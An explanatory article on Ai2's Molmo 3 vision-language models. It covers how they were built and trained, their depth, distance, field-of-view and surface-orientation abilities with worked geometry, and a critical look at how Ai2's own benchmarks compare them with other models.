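# Molmo 3: Ai2's open vision-language model with 3D understanding

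## What Molmo 3 is and how it was trained

Molmo 3 is a family of two vision-language models released on 3 December 2026 by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute in Seattle. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images or video together with text and responds with text or locations, such as a point on a picture or an outline around an object. The smaller model has about 4 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and the larger has about 8 billion.

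Ai2's earlier Molmo models could mark things in a 2D image. Molmo 3 also works in 3D, estimating the distance in metres from the camera to a point, which way a surface faces, and where a point in one photograph appears in another photograph of the same room. *Molmo 3* (Wiggers, 2026), Ai2's announcement, describes a family of models that combines scene geometry, 3D grounding, and spatial and embodied reasoning, while keeping the general image and video skills of Molmo 2. Grounding means tying words to places in an image, video or scene. Embodied reasoning means working out what a body, usually a robot's, could do in that scene.

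Ai2 sorted its test results into 13 capability groups. According to *8B模型，11项视觉能力超GPT-6 Astra，化身看猫神器* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site 智东西, the 8B model scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 11 of the groups. It scored higher in all 13 than Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, which has more than three times as many parameters. Molmo 3 and Qwen3.8-27B have open weights, so anyone may download and run them, while GPT-6 Astra is closed.

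Ai2 says in its announcement, quoted in らぼまる's *Molmo 3、公開 深度・法線予測でGemini 4 Argonを上回る* (2026), that Molmo 3 beats the general-purpose open-weight models in spatial and embodied question answering "on average", so a lead in a group may not extend to every test in it. The 13 groups also fall within Molmo 3's specialty, perception, while GPT-6 Astra is a general system. Molmo 3's model card, the fact sheet that Ai2 publishes with the weights, excludes coding, tool use and operating a computer, as Local Model Watch's *Ai2、3D理解・グラウンディング特化のオープンVLM「Molmo 3」を公開* (2026) explains. The headline result is therefore about how far a small model can get in one area when its makers build the training data for that area.

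### From a picture to an answer

One of Ai2's demonstration pictures shows a black and white cat on the floor of a room, an orange cat on a cat tree, and a grey cat on a bed in the bedroom beyond. Suppose a user supplies this picture and asks, "Where is the grey cat?"

The model receives the picture as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for its red, green and blue. A network called the vision encoder turns these pixels into a grid of feature vectors, which are lists of numbers that describe what is in each part of the image. The encoder accepts only a small square of fixed size (378 pixels a side in Molmo 2), so the software cuts the picture into overlapping squares, called crops, and resizes each one to fit.

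Cropping preserves detail. Suppose the grey cat is 100 pixels wide in a photograph 4,000 pixels wide. If the software shrank the whole photograph to a width of 378 pixels, the cat would be about nine pixels wide, too small to recognise. If it instead split the photograph into crops, three across and two down, and shrank each to that width, the cat would be about 28 pixels wide. The earlier Molmo models also encode a shrunken copy of the full picture to preserve the overall layout of the room.

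The encoder next divides each crop into patches 14 pixels wide, so a 378-pixel crop gives a 27-by-27 grid of 729 patches. It turns the pixels of each patch into a vector and passes all the vectors through a stack of layers. In every layer, each vector takes in information from the others, weighted by how relevant the network computes it to be. This operation is called attention, and a network built around it is a transformer. A patch of grey fur, taken alone, could as easily be part of a rug, but after many layers of attention its vector also reflects the ear above it and the bedspread below.

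A small network, the connector, then links the encoder to the language backbone, the pretrained text model on which the VLM is built. The connector merges neighbouring patches to save space, in two-by-two blocks for still images in the earlier Molmo models. It also converts each vector to the length the language backbone uses. The output is a series of image tokens. A token is one unit of a model's input or output: a piece of text, a piece of an image or a special symbol. Using the figures above, six crops and the shrunken copy make 5,103 patches, and merging them in fours leaves about 1,300 image tokens for one photograph.

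The words of the question become tokens too, and the language backbone receives the whole series, image and text together. From this point on it works as it would with text alone. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one (often the likeliest), appends it to the series, and the backbone computes again. "The" comes first, then "grey", then "cat", until the answer "The grey cat is on the bed" is complete. If *v* stands for the image tokens, *q* for the question and *a*₁ to *a*ₙ for the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

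P(*a* | *v*, *q*) = P(*a*₁ | *v*, *q*) × P(*a*₂ | *v*, *q*, *a*₁) × … × P(*a*ₙ | *v*, *q*, *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ₋₁)

Training uses the same formula. The software takes an example with a known correct answer, computes the probability the model gives that answer, and changes the parameters slightly to raise it. A VLM acquires all its skills by repeating this over millions of examples, so the examples largely determine what those skills are. For instance, a model learns to describe images from captions and to point at things from examples with marked points.

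A VLM can describe a room fluently and still be poor at measuring it. Each pixel corresponds to a line of sight from the camera, and an object anywhere along that line can appear at the same pixel. Captions do little to resolve this ambiguity, since "a grey cat on a bed" fits a photograph taken from two metres away as well as one taken from six. The picture does contain clues to distance, such as the usual size of a cat, the lines of the floor and which objects hide others, but a model is unlikely to learn to convert them into metres unless some of its training answers are in metres.

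### Molmo and Molmo 2

Ai2 released the first Molmo, which handled images, in 2024. SiliconANGLE's *Allen Institute for AI introduces Molmo 2* (2025) highlights its pointing, the ability to identify and tag objects in a picture as well as describe it. Pointing makes an answer easier to check. If a user asks how many cups are on a table and the model marks each one it counts with a dot, the user can see whether any cup has two dots or none instead of having to recount them.

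Each dot had only a horizontal and a vertical position in the picture. Molmo could put a dot on the grey cat, but the dot didn't show how far away the cat was or how the surface under it sloped. The dot also didn't help find the same cat in a second photograph taken from the other side of the room, because that takes a model that can relate several views to one another.

Molmo 2 followed on 16 December 2025 and could process video and several images at once. *Molmo2* (Clark, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents three versions, with 4, 7 and 8 billion parameters. The 7-billion version is built on Olmo, Ai2's open language model, which Ai2 says gives researchers a system that is open from end to end. Ai2 assembled nine new datasets for the training, with more than nine million examples in total. According to Ai2's press release, they include descriptions of more than 100,000 videos, averaging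 more than 900 words each. The datasets also cover pointing in video and tracking several objects from frame to frame.

According to The Robot Report, the 8-billion-parameter Molmo 2 outperformed the original 72-billion-parameter Molmo from 2024 in accuracy, temporal understanding and pixel-level grounding. Ai2 says Molmo 2 also beat Google's Gemini 3 at tracking objects in video. Molmo 3's headline result is similar, with a compact model trained on purpose-built data beating a larger general model at a particular skill.

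In its newsletter that month, Ai2 (2025) wrote of vision models that "ground understanding in space and time", but Molmo 2 still located things only in the two-dimensional image. A Molmo 2 track is a list of pixel positions with times attached. If the camera swings left while the grey cat sleeps, the cat's position in the frame moves right, and it is impossible to tell from the track alone whether the camera turned or the cat walked. Telling the two apart requires the 3D positions of the camera and the cat in the room, which Molmo 2 did not output.

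Ai2 worked on several of the missing capabilities during 2026. Ai2's *Molmo3*, the collection page for the new models on the sharing site Hugging Face, also lists collections newer than Molmo 2, including MolmoPoint, WildDet3D and the MolmoAct2 robot models. Molmo 3 combines pointing, 3D boxes and geometry in one model.

### What Ai2 built it from

Ai2 built both Molmo 3 models from existing ones by copying their trained parameters and training them further. The 4B model starts from Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 and the 8B model from Qwen3-8B, both text models that Alibaba published in 2025. Both Molmo 3 models use Google's SigLIP 2 so400m as their vision encoder. Because these components could already handle language and recognise things in images, Ai2's training could concentrate on connecting and extending those abilities.

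The encoder's earlier training explains both its strength and its weak spot. Google trained the original SigLIP on pictures paired with captions. For any picture and any caption the network computes a similarity *s*, and from it a probability that the two belong together:

P(match) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*ts* + *b*))

Here *t* and *b* are numbers learned with the rest of the network. Training raises this probability for true pairs and lowers it for false ones. This produces features that help identify what is in an image, such as a cat rather than a cushion, but does little to make the encoder record exactly where things are. For SigLIP 2, Google added training tasks, such as filling in hidden parts of an image, that sharpen the features of individual patches. Tasks like estimating depth and surface orientation stand to benefit because they need an answer at a particular point. The "400m" in the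 name means the encoder has about 400 million parameters.

The 4B and 8B models are named after the sizes of their language backbones. Hugging Face labels them 5B and 9B. The difference presumably comes from the encoder and other parts Ai2 added, and from rounding.

The backbones of the 4B and 8B models differ in more than size. The 4B model's is a July 2025 revision that Alibaba tuned specifically to follow instructions, while the 8B model's is the original release from that spring. The 4B model comes out slightly ahead on some of the geometric tests, and Local Model Watch concludes that the bigger model is not always the better one. That is true in practice, but comparing these two models cannot isolate the effect of size because their backbones were also trained differently.

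Molmo 2's 4B and 8B versions also used Qwen3 backbones and a SigLIP 2 encoder, so Molmo 3's new abilities come mainly from Ai2's changes to the training data and the way the model expresses a location. The backbones were well over a year old when Ai2 released Molmo 3, yet the 8B version beat Qwen3.8-27B, a later-generation Qwen model, in all 13 groups.

Molmo 3 divides an image into at most eight crops by default. Raising this limit with the `max_crops` setting helps with finely detailed images, but it produces a longer token sequence, which takes more memory and time to process.

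Besides text, the model accepts a single image, several images or a video. Users can also supply points, for instance to ask about the spot at the corner of a table without describing it in words. They can optionally add a depth map, an image in which each pixel stores a distance instead of a colour. Some robots and phones have a sensor that produces one. Without a depth map, the model works from the ordinary picture, and Molmo 3 is interesting mainly for how well it does this.

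The outputs are more varied than those of Molmo 2:

- text, including captions, counts and answers to questions;
- points, in one image, across several views or through a video;
- segmentation masks, which mark every pixel that belongs to an object;
- depth, the distance from the camera to a point;
- surface normals, the directions at right angles to a surface, which give the way it faces;
- directions of motion, such as the way to pull a handle;
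- 3D boxes, which enclose an object in space and so give its position and its extent.

The model can also estimate the field of view, the angle the camera captured. It has dedicated output components, called heads, for points and masks. It marks locations with special tokens, whereas the first Molmo wrote coordinates as text.

Molmo 3 does not support prompts that alternate between images and text, or prompts that combine a video with a still image. The model card lists English as the only supported language.

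### Two stages of training

According to 智东西, Ai2 trained both sizes in two stages. The first stage uses about 12.9 million single-image examples, which cover describing images, finding and counting objects, estimating depth and judging which way surfaces face. Many of the geometric labels came from noisy or incomplete 3D data, which Ai2 filtered point by point.

Ai2 used a single stage to teach the model to describe what things are and measure where they are, rather than teaching description first. Both kinds of example therefore shape the same parameters from early on. Each skill plausibly helps the other. Recognising a cat helps in judging its distance, since cats vary little in size, and judging distance helps in telling a real cat from one on a poster.

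The next stage keeps single images and adds video and sets of images. Its pool of 22.32 million unique examples combines Molmo 2's supervised fine-tuning data, samples from the first stage, and data for the new tasks. The model learns to find the same point from a different viewpoint, answer questions about the layout of a scene, and handle instructions about actions, while continuing to practise its earlier skills.

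The opening stage's 12.9 million is the number of times the training software drew an example, including any repeats. The later stage's 22.32 million is the number of distinct examples in the pool, however often each was drawn, so we can't conclude from these totals that the later stage was nearly twice as long. The later stage does have considerable variety, and it contains much more than the new 3D tasks.

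A training sequence in this stage holds at most 8 images or 128 frames of video. At two frames a second, 128 frames cover 64 seconds, so a longer video has to be sampled at a lower rate. The limit exists because frames take a lot of computation. Molmo 2 merges the patches of a video frame more heavily than those of a still image, in three-by-three blocks, which leaves 81 tokens per frame. The 128 frames therefore come to 10,368 tokens, about eight times as many as the photograph of the cats. Attention compares every token with every other, so its computation grows with the square of the sequence length and is about 64 times as great for the video as for the photograph.

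Ai2 reduced the encoder's work by grouping spatial questions about the same images. It combined 6.02 million question-answer pairs into 2.6 million training examples, with an average of about 2.3 pairs each, so that the encoder processes each set of images once for all the questions about it instead of once per question. This removes more than half of the encoding work for that part of the data.

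Saving compute is also one good reason to train on single images first. They make short sequences, and a model can learn much of what it needs about depth, surfaces and the names of things from them. Teaching these basics with sequences several times as long would waste compute. Ai2 used a 4B model from this first stage for its controlled experiment on filtering the surface labels, so it didn't need a complete training run for each variant.

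Another reason is that some of the skills depend on others. To find the corner of a table in a second photograph, a model has to recognise the table, judge how it stands in the room and work out how the view changes when the camera moves. The first two are single-image skills. A model that still confuses near with far in one picture would learn little from examples that require it to reconcile two. The argument is similar to the one for teaching arithmetic before algebra, and similarly loose, because practice with several views of a room could well improve depth estimates from one picture, since several views contain information about depth that a single view lacks.

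Training in this order risks catastrophic forgetting. A neural network tends to lose some of its earlier skill when it moves on to new material, because training changes the same parameters to suit the new examples. The usual remedy is to keep old material in the mix. Ai2 included samples from the opening stage to preserve what the model had learned about geometry, and Molmo 2's data to preserve its general image and video skills. This mostly worked, though Local Model Watch notes small declines against Molmo 2 on tasks with long videos, where one might expect some loss in a model now trained on other things as well.

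### New datasets and benchmarks

Ai2 built eleven new datasets to train Molmo 3 and eleven new benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with known answers and a scoring rule) to test it. According to 智东西, Ai2 built the datasets because existing spatial data was scattered across tasks and formats, and most images with 3D labels showed either the inside of buildings or the view from a car. A model that learned depth from those images alone might do badly in other settings, such as a market or a mountain path. The benchmarks fill a gap in existing tests, which covered 3D perception and grounding only in part.

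The table gives the datasets and benchmarks that 智东西 and Local Model Watch mention by name and that carry most of the 3D work.

| Name | Kind | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| DepthPoints | Dataset | Distance from the camera to points in a picture |
| NormPoints | Dataset | The way a surface faces at a given point |
| MultiViewPoints | Dataset | Finding one point again from other viewpoints |
| DoPoints | Dataset | Steps of a task, each with a place to act and a direction to move |
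| Molmo3-SR | Dataset | Questions and answers about the layout of 3D scenes |
| Depth-Eval | Benchmark | Distance from the camera to a point |
| Distance-Eval | Benchmark | Distance in space between two points |
| Normal-Eval | Benchmark | The way a surface faces |
| 2D MVP-Eval | Benchmark | Position and visibility of a matching point in other views |
| 3D MVP-Eval | Benchmark | Multi-view pointing in three dimensions |
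| PixMoPoints-Eval2 | Benchmark | Pointing at objects and outlining them |

The new benchmarks also take in the detection of objects in 3D and guidance on how to carry out an action.

The datasets get their answers from different sources, which affects how far one can trust them. For DepthPoints, NormPoints and MultiViewPoints, Ai2 took measurements and estimates from existing sources and checked them against one another. For DoPoints, a model drafted the steps of each task, and people then marked the places and movements by hand. The answers in Molmo3-SR are calculated from the geometry of a 3D scene, and a language model only words the questions. A wrong answer in Molmo3-SR would therefore point to an error in the scene data or the calculation, while one in DoPoints could be a matter of judgement, since there is often more than one sensible place to grip a brush.

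The table includes several pairs of a training dataset and a benchmark for the same skill: DepthPoints and Depth-Eval, NormPoints and Normal-Eval, and MultiViewPoints and the two MVP tests. This is a legitimate way to measure a new ability, but part of any gap on these benchmarks will reflect practice with the task. Molmo 3 was trained extensively on the same kind of question, while a general model such as GPT-6 Astra may never have had to give the depth of a marked point in metres. Tests from outside Ai2 are therefore a useful check. Ai2 ran several, including MegaDepth and Stanford2D3D for the camera's field of view, CrossPoint for matching points between views, and SACo/Gold for outlining objects.

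## Estimating depth, distance and the camera's field of view

In one of Ai2's demonstrations, a user asks how far three cats are from the camera. Molmo 3 estimates 3.2 metres for the black and white cat on the floor, 3.5 for the orange one on the cat tree and 5.7 for the grey one on the bed. 智东西 found these figures broadly consistent with the layout of the room. That supports the order of the distances, but confirming the exact values would require physical measurements.

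Ai2 tests how well Molmo 3 estimates the depth of a single point, the distance between two points in space, and the camera's field of view. These estimates are related because the same depth corresponds to different positions in the room depending on how wide the camera's view is.

### Why one photograph does not fix distances

A room and an exact dollhouse copy one-tenth the size can produce the same photograph. If the photographer stands 3.2 metres from a cat in the room and then 32 centimetres from the toy cat in the dollhouse, every line of sight runs at the same angle and ends on the same colour. Even someone who knew the exact shape of the scene couldn't work out its size from the angles alone.

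The camera adds another uncertainty, because a cat can fill the same part of the frame when photographed close up with a wide-angle lens or from across the room with a long lens. *Grounded 3D-Aware Spatial Vision-Language Modeling* (Cheng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes an object's size, its depth and the camera's properties as entangled in a single view.

A trained model gets around this with cues such as the usual size of a cat. On a level floor, things farther away also touch the ground higher in the picture, and parallel lines such as floorboards converge in a way that depends on the lens. These cues can mislead. For example, a life-size cat on a poster is the usual size of a cat, but all of it is at the same depth as the wall.

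According to *Unlocking Dense Metric Depth Estimation in VLMs* (2026), MiDaS and DPT, two earlier models that just estimate geometry, handled varied pictures by giving only relative depth, which leaves the scale and a constant offset unknown. Later models of this kind aimed for metric depth, in metres. ZoeDepth has separate output components for different kinds of scene, Metric3D converts every picture to the form a single standard camera would have given it, and UniDepth estimates the camera's properties along with the depth.

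### From pixels to metres

The usual model of a camera is the pinhole, in which all light passes through a single point. Let *Z* be the depth of a point, measured straight ahead along the optical axis, and *X* its distance to the right of that axis. The point appears in pixel column

u = c + f X / Z

where *c* is the middle column and *f* is the focal length, expressed in pixels. In the dollhouse *X* and *Z* both shrink to a tenth, their ratio stays the same, and so does *u*.

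The focal length follows from the width of the picture, *W*, and the horizontal field of view:

f = W / (2 tan(FoV/2))

Turning the first formula round gives the sideways position of a point whose depth is known:

X = Z (u − c) / f

For example, in a picture 1,000 pixels wide with a field of view of 60°, *f* is about 866. One point has a depth of 3.2 metres and lies 200 pixels left of the centre. Another has a depth of 5.7 metres and lies 300 pixels right of it. Both are on the middle row, so there is no vertical difference between them. Their sideways positions are −0.74 and 1.97 metres, a difference of 2.71 metres. Their depths differ by 2.5 metres, so by Pythagoras' theorem the distance between them is √(2.71² + 2.5²), or about 3.69 metres.

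Assuming a 90° field of view lowers the focal length to 500, changes the sideways positions to −1.28 and 3.42 metres, and gives a distance of 5.32 metres.

Ai2 scores depths and distances with a measure called δ1.25, the share of estimates that differ from the true value by a factor of less than 1.25. An estimate *d* of a true value *d\** passes if

max(d / d\*, d\* / d) < 1.25

The wrong distance fails because 5.32 divided by 3.69 is 1.44, which is above the limit of 1.25. For a true depth of 5.7 metres, any estimate between 4.56 and 7.13 metres passes. This is a loose standard for some purposes. If the two nearer cats are 3.2 and 3.5 metres away, a model could estimate 3.9 and 2.9 metres, reversing their order, and still pass on both.

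The calculation above changed the angle but not the depths. A model that judges depth from familiar sizes would probably get both wrong, since an object of real height *S* that is *s* pixels tall has a depth of *fS*/*s*. If it uses a focal length of 500 instead of 866, the two depths shrink to 1.85 and 3.29 metres, each too small by a factor of 1.73. The sideways positions are still right because the errors in *Z* and *f* cancel, and the distance between the points is 3.07 metres. That distance passes, though both depths fail badly. It makes sense to run both depth and distance tests because they catch somewhat different mistakes.

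"Depth" can mean either *Z* or the straight-line distance from the camera to the point, which is longer for anything off the axis. In the example, the farther point has a *Z* of 5.7 metres but lies 6.03 metres from the camera. At the side edge of a 60° picture, this distance is 15% longer than *Z*, and at the edge of a 90° picture it is 41% longer, which is more than δ1.25 allows. Ai2's question about how far the cats are from the camera suggests the straight-line distance, while depth models usually predict *Z*. Local Model Watch's definition of Ai2's depth test fits either meaning. The choice matters little for most points in ordinary photographs.

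### Learning to answer in metres

Ai2 checked the labels in DepthPoints, its training dataset for this skill, using the methods described in the section on surface orientation. It applied the same checks to more than 30 data sources in all. Users of the finished model can mark a point or name an object, as in the question about the cats.

Molmo 3 has dedicated output components only for points and masks, so the number presumably comes from the language backbone as ordinary text. If so, training on a depth of 5.7 metres means raising the probability of the tokens that spell "5.7". The training formula treats 5.6 and 9.7 simply as wrong tokens, even though 5.6 is much closer to the correct depth. The method is workable because there are many examples. Similar pictures have labels of 5.5, 5.8 and 6.0, so the model learns to spread its probability over nearby values.

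*DepthLM* (Cai, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence that the method can work. It trained existing VLMs to give the distance of a marked point in a plain sentence, to two decimal places, without changing the network's design or the training objective. With one labelled point per picture and about 16 million pictures, accuracy passed 80% on δ1.25, about the same as models built only for depth, which typically learn from tens of thousands of labelled pixels per picture. Cai and colleagues concluded that the variety of the pictures matters more than the number of labels on each, which favours a dataset of scattered points like DepthPoints. They also tried reinforcement learning, rewarding answers for being close to the truth. It was about as accurate for the same number of examples, but took 8 to 16 times as much computation per example.

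Cai and colleagues traced the weakness of ordinary VLMs to two other causes. One is that the model had trouble matching pixel coordinates given as text to a place in the picture. A small error at the edge of a chair can put the point on the wall behind it. Marking the point with a small arrow on the picture worked better, by about 15 percentage points in indoor scenes. Molmo 3 addresses the same problem with special tokens for locations.

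The other cause is the camera. Cai and colleagues compared four remedies: mixing pictures from different cameras, writing the camera's properties into the question, having the model predict the direction of the line of sight before the depth, and resizing every picture to a focal length of 1,000 pixels. After resizing, a cat of a given size at a given distance takes up the same number of pixels whichever camera took the picture. Resizing doubled the accuracy of the other approaches, none of which did better than simple mixing. Cheng and colleagues resize pictures to the same focal length for their model.

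Resizing requires the focal length, which a user with a picture from the internet rarely has. The inputs that Local Model Watch lists for Molmo 3 don't include it, so the model apparently has to estimate it from the picture. This is harder, and DepthLM's results might have led one to expect poor performance. But DepthLM's comparison used 500,000 training examples, while Ai2 drew about 12.9 million in Molmo 3's first training stage, though only some concern depth. Perhaps a VLM can learn to tell cameras apart if it is trained on pictures from enough of them.

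MoGe-2, a specialist geometry model from Microsoft Research and its university partners, instead predicts a 3D position for every pixel at once. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *MoGe-2* that training a network to predict positions directly in metres is unstable, because the numbers range from the size of a room to the size of a landscape and errors in the overall scale interfere with learning shape. Their model predicts the shape without a unit, estimates a single scale factor from a summary of the whole picture, and multiplies the two. A model that writes its answers as text avoids part of this difficulty, because "0.5" and "50" are both short strings of tokens and a large distance doesn't produce a larger training signal than a small one.

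### The scores

Depth-Eval, Ai2's test of point depth, reports δ1.25 averaged over 17 datasets. These are the results that Local Model Watch and 智东西 give:

| Model | Kind | Depth-Eval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Molmo 3 4B | VLM trained for the task | 83.6 |
| Molmo 3 8B | VLM trained for the task | 83.0 |
| MoGe-2 | Geometry specialist | 63.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | General, closed | 62.0 |
| DepthLM 12B | VLM trained for depth | 52.4 |
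| Qwen3.8-27B | General, open weights | 36.7 |

Gemini 4 Argon scored 62.0, the best of any model available only through a company's servers, so GPT-6 Astra scored no higher. Molmo 3 8B's estimates are wrong by a factor of 1.25 or more for 17% of points, compared with 38% for Gemini 4 Argon. The δ1.25 metric doesn't measure how far beyond that threshold an error is, which would matter a great deal for a robot about to close its gripper.

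Distance-Eval applies the same standard to the distance between two points in space. The 4B model scored 77.3 and the 8B model 76.0, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 58.3 and GPT-6 Astra with 55.2. Qwen3.8-27B scored 36.3 with its thinking mode on, in which it writes out its reasoning before answering. Both Molmo 3 models scored six or seven points lower than on Depth-Eval, which is unsurprising because estimating distance requires combining two depths with the angle between two lines of sight.

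Ai2 tested field-of-view estimation on two existing collections: MegaDepth, mainly tourists' photographs of landmarks, and Stanford2D3D, which shows building interiors. The score is an error, presumably in degrees, so lower is better. On MegaDepth, both sizes of Molmo 3 had an error of 2.3, compared with 3.6 for the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, and 14.1 for the best other open-weight model, Gemma 4 12B. On Stanford2D3D, the 4B version of Molmo 3 had an error of 4.0 and the 8B version 4.6, compared with 7.0 for the best closed model, GPT-6 Astra, and 13.2 for the best other open-weight model, Gemma 4 26B A4B.

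In the worked example, overestimating the 60° field of view by 2.3° increases the estimated distance between the two points by about 3%, and overestimating it by 3.6° increases the distance by about 4%. An error of 14.1° adds about 18%, which is most of the tolerance, even if the model's depth estimates are exact.

GPT-6 Astra's error of 7.0° would add only about 8%, yet the model got 45% of the distances in Distance-Eval wrong by a factor of 1.25 or more. Its main difficulty is therefore probably in judging the depths or finding the right points. This is only an indication, because a low average error can still include some very large ones and the two tests use different pictures.

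### What a developer's own test measures

Faisal (2026) points out in *Ai2 Releases Molmo 3, an Open AI Model That Sees in 3D* that the headline numbers come from Ai2's own benchmarks and that independent testing is still to come. Ai2 chose the datasets, question format and scoring rule, and had trained Molmo 3 on the same kind of question, while the general models had only a prompt to guide them.

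Training on DepthPoints gives a model some advantages that have little to do with seeing in 3D, such as learning what range of distances to expect. A model that answered "2.5 metres" to every question without looking at the picture would be marked correct for every point between 2 and 3.125 metres away, which covers a good part of an ordinary room. Cai and colleagues found that most VLMs of 2025 did little better than a constant answer, especially indoors. Adding the best constant answer's score on Depth-Eval to Ai2's results would show how much of Qwen3.8-27B's score of 36.7 comes from looking at the picture.

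The way a question identifies a point can also affect the answer. In Cai and colleagues' experiments, drawing markers on the image improved answers even from VLMs that had been trained with coordinates in text. If Ai2 gave the closed models coordinates, some of their errors would come from locating the wrong point, and a marker on the image would raise their scores. This could narrow the 21-point gap but seems unlikely to close it. Ai2's list of rivals also leaves out OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, from November. The announcement, as らぼまる quotes it, names its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra.

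None of this applies in the same way to the specialist models, MoGe-2 and DepthLM, which were trained extensively on metric depth. Molmo 3's leads of 19 and 31 points over them need another explanation. DepthLM's result is more puzzling because, on the same measure, it scored above 80% on its developers' own collection of eight datasets but 52.4% on Ai2's 17.

One possible reason is that DepthLM's training data covers only two kinds of scene. Cai and colleagues trained it on seven datasets, three of street scenes filmed from cars and four of interiors. According to Ai2, these two settings dominate existing images with 3D labels, which is why it built new datasets. If Depth-Eval includes many other kinds of scene, DepthLM would do badly on them. In that case the result is fair and supports the case for broader data.

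The focal length is another possible reason, since DepthLM needs it to resize the picture. If the tester supplies a value 30% too long, every depth comes out about 30% too long, and the model fails at every point even if its estimates would otherwise be exact. The two meanings of depth could also contribute, since DepthLM gives the straight-line distance and MoGe-2 gives *Z*. Converting one into the other requires knowing the camera's properties.

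Rescaling could change the scores even more. Before scoring, researchers often multiply a model's depths by whatever factor best fits the true ones, to test the shape of a scene separately from its size. Wang and colleagues report that ZoeDepth, a model from 2023, reaches 83.9% on ten datasets with this rescaling. That is as high as Molmo 3's score on Depth-Eval, though on an easier task and different images. A comparison in metres can't use rescaling, and Ai2's results for the specialists only make sense if they were scored without it.

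The test pictures may also resemble the training pictures, because accurate depth labels are expensive and researchers often reuse the same public datasets. Cai and colleagues, who say that good test sets are limited, used three datasets for both training and testing, and kept about ten scenes from each out of training. This prevents a model from memorising the answers, but the test scenes still come from the same cameras, often in the same kind of building or on the same make of car. A model that recognises a dataset's style can infer which camera was used, and so avoids half of the problem of scale without solving it. Wang and colleagues disclose this overlap by shading the scores in their tables for any model trained on some of the test datasets.

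With more than 30 training sources and 17 datasets in the test, some overlap between Ai2's own collections is quite possible. Outsiders couldn't check this on the day of release because Ai2's collection page held the two models but no datasets or benchmarks. Faisal notes that some of the training repositories still listed code and data as forthcoming. Once Ai2 publishes the datasets and benchmarks, anyone can compare the lists, which isn't possible for Gemini 4 Argon or GPT-6 Astra.

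Researchers in this field often build a test along with the model. *DepthEvidence* (Wei, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents a 4-billion-parameter model that estimates depth for the whole picture and passes the measurements to its language part. The same paper introduces a benchmark of questions about depth, on which the model has the highest accuracy for both relative and metric questions. There is often a good reason to build a new test, since a new ability may have no suitable one yet, and tests made for models that produce complete depth maps don't suit a model that answers questions about single points. Cai and colleagues put together their own collection partly to compare VLMs with depth-map models on equal terms.

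The field-of-view results offer a partial check, because Ai2 didn't make the pictures in MegaDepth or Stanford2D3D. Molmo 3 leads there too, by a smaller margin. Together, the results make a strong case that Molmo 3 is better than a general model at estimating distances from a photograph when neither has outside help. But a general model can have such help, and Molmo 3's model card suggests using Molmo 3 as a tool within a larger system. I would most like to see Molmo 3's claimed lead over the specialists replicated elsewhere, on new pictures from cameras that appear in nobody's training data.

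### Why the 4B model keeps up with the 8B

The smaller model leads by 0.6 points on Depth-Eval, 1.3 on Distance-Eval and 0.6 on Stanford2D3D, and ties with the larger one on MegaDepth. Some of this lead may be chance. If Depth-Eval had 1,000 points from each of its 17 datasets, the choice of points alone would give each model's score a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points. Retraining the same model with the examples in a different order would also change the scores. It is safer to conclude that doubling the size of the language backbone brought no visible gain.

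A plausible reason is that both models have the same vision encoder and so start from the same features of the picture. If those features don't record where the bed meets the floor, a larger language backbone can't recover it. The answer is also only a few tokens long and requires no knowledge of history or grammar, so extra language capacity would help little, whereas it might help with a question that takes several steps of reasoning.

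Results from other groups support this. Cai and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model was more than twice as accurate as GPT-5 and most other leading VLMs of its time, and Wei and colleagues also chose a 4-billion-parameter model. Differences in how the two Qwen3 backbones were trained may explain the rest. To separate the effects, Ai2 would have to train two sizes from the same generation of backbone, or keep the backbone and enlarge the encoder. If the reasoning about the encoder is right, enlarging the encoder should improve depth estimates more than enlarging the backbone.

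## Estimating which way a surface faces

In another Ai2 demonstration, a user asks which way the floor and the two side walls of a room face. Molmo 3 answers in words and with arrows. 智东西 judged the directions essentially right and said the answer clearly distinguished the level floor from the walls.

Each arrow shows a surface normal, the direction at right angles to the surface at a given point. The floor's normal points up, and a wall's points into the room. These cases are easy because the two normals are 90° apart, and an arrow drawn on a picture looks right even when it is several degrees off.

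As with depth, a user can mark a point or name an object, according to Local Model Watch. Either works equally well for a floor, since every point on it faces the same way. Marking a point is more exact for a cat, which has no single normal because its back faces the ceiling and its flanks face the walls. Ai2's announcement, as らぼまる quotes it, calls this "point-to-normal prediction".

### What normals are useful for

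A robot that puts a cup on a shelf needs the shelf to be nearly level. The cup starts to slide when the slope exceeds

θ = arctan μ

where μ is the coefficient of friction between cup and shelf. If μ is 0.3, the limit is about 17°. The same limit applies to a grasp. A gripper's finger holds best when it pushes straight along the normal, and it slips when its push departs from the normal by more than arctan μ. A robot that knows the normals can look for two points on an object where both fingers stay within the limit.

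Augmented reality apps need normals too. If an app hangs a virtual picture one metre wide on a real wall and its estimate of the wall's normal is off by 5°, one edge of the picture ends up about 4 centimetres behind the wall.

Normals are usually given relative to the camera's axes, not the room's. When the camera points 30° downward, the floor's normal is tilted 30° from the camera's "up" direction. To judge whether a shelf is level, a robot therefore also needs to know how its camera is tilted.

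### Computing a normal from three points

Three nearby points *A*, *B* and *C* that don't lie on one line define a small flat patch. Subtracting *A* from the other two gives two directions within the patch, and their cross product is at right angles to both:

n = (B − A) × (C − A)

The cross product of two vectors *p* and *q* is

p × q = (p₂q₃ − p₃q₂, p₃q₁ − p₁q₃, p₁q₂ − p₂q₁)

If we measure positions in metres to the right, upwards and away from the camera, three points on a wall that recedes to the right at 45° could be *A* = (0, 0, 3), *B* = (1, 0, 4) and *C* = (0, 1, 3). Subtracting *A* from *B* and *C* gives (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0), whose cross product is (−1, 0, 1). This points into the wall, so we reverse it to (1, 0, −1). Dividing by its length, √2, gives (0.71, 0, −0.71). The wall faces equally to the right and towards the camera.

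In the dollhouse copy of the room, every coordinate is a tenth as large, but each surface's normal is the same. The uncertainty of scale that makes depth hard to judge from one photograph therefore does not affect surface orientation.

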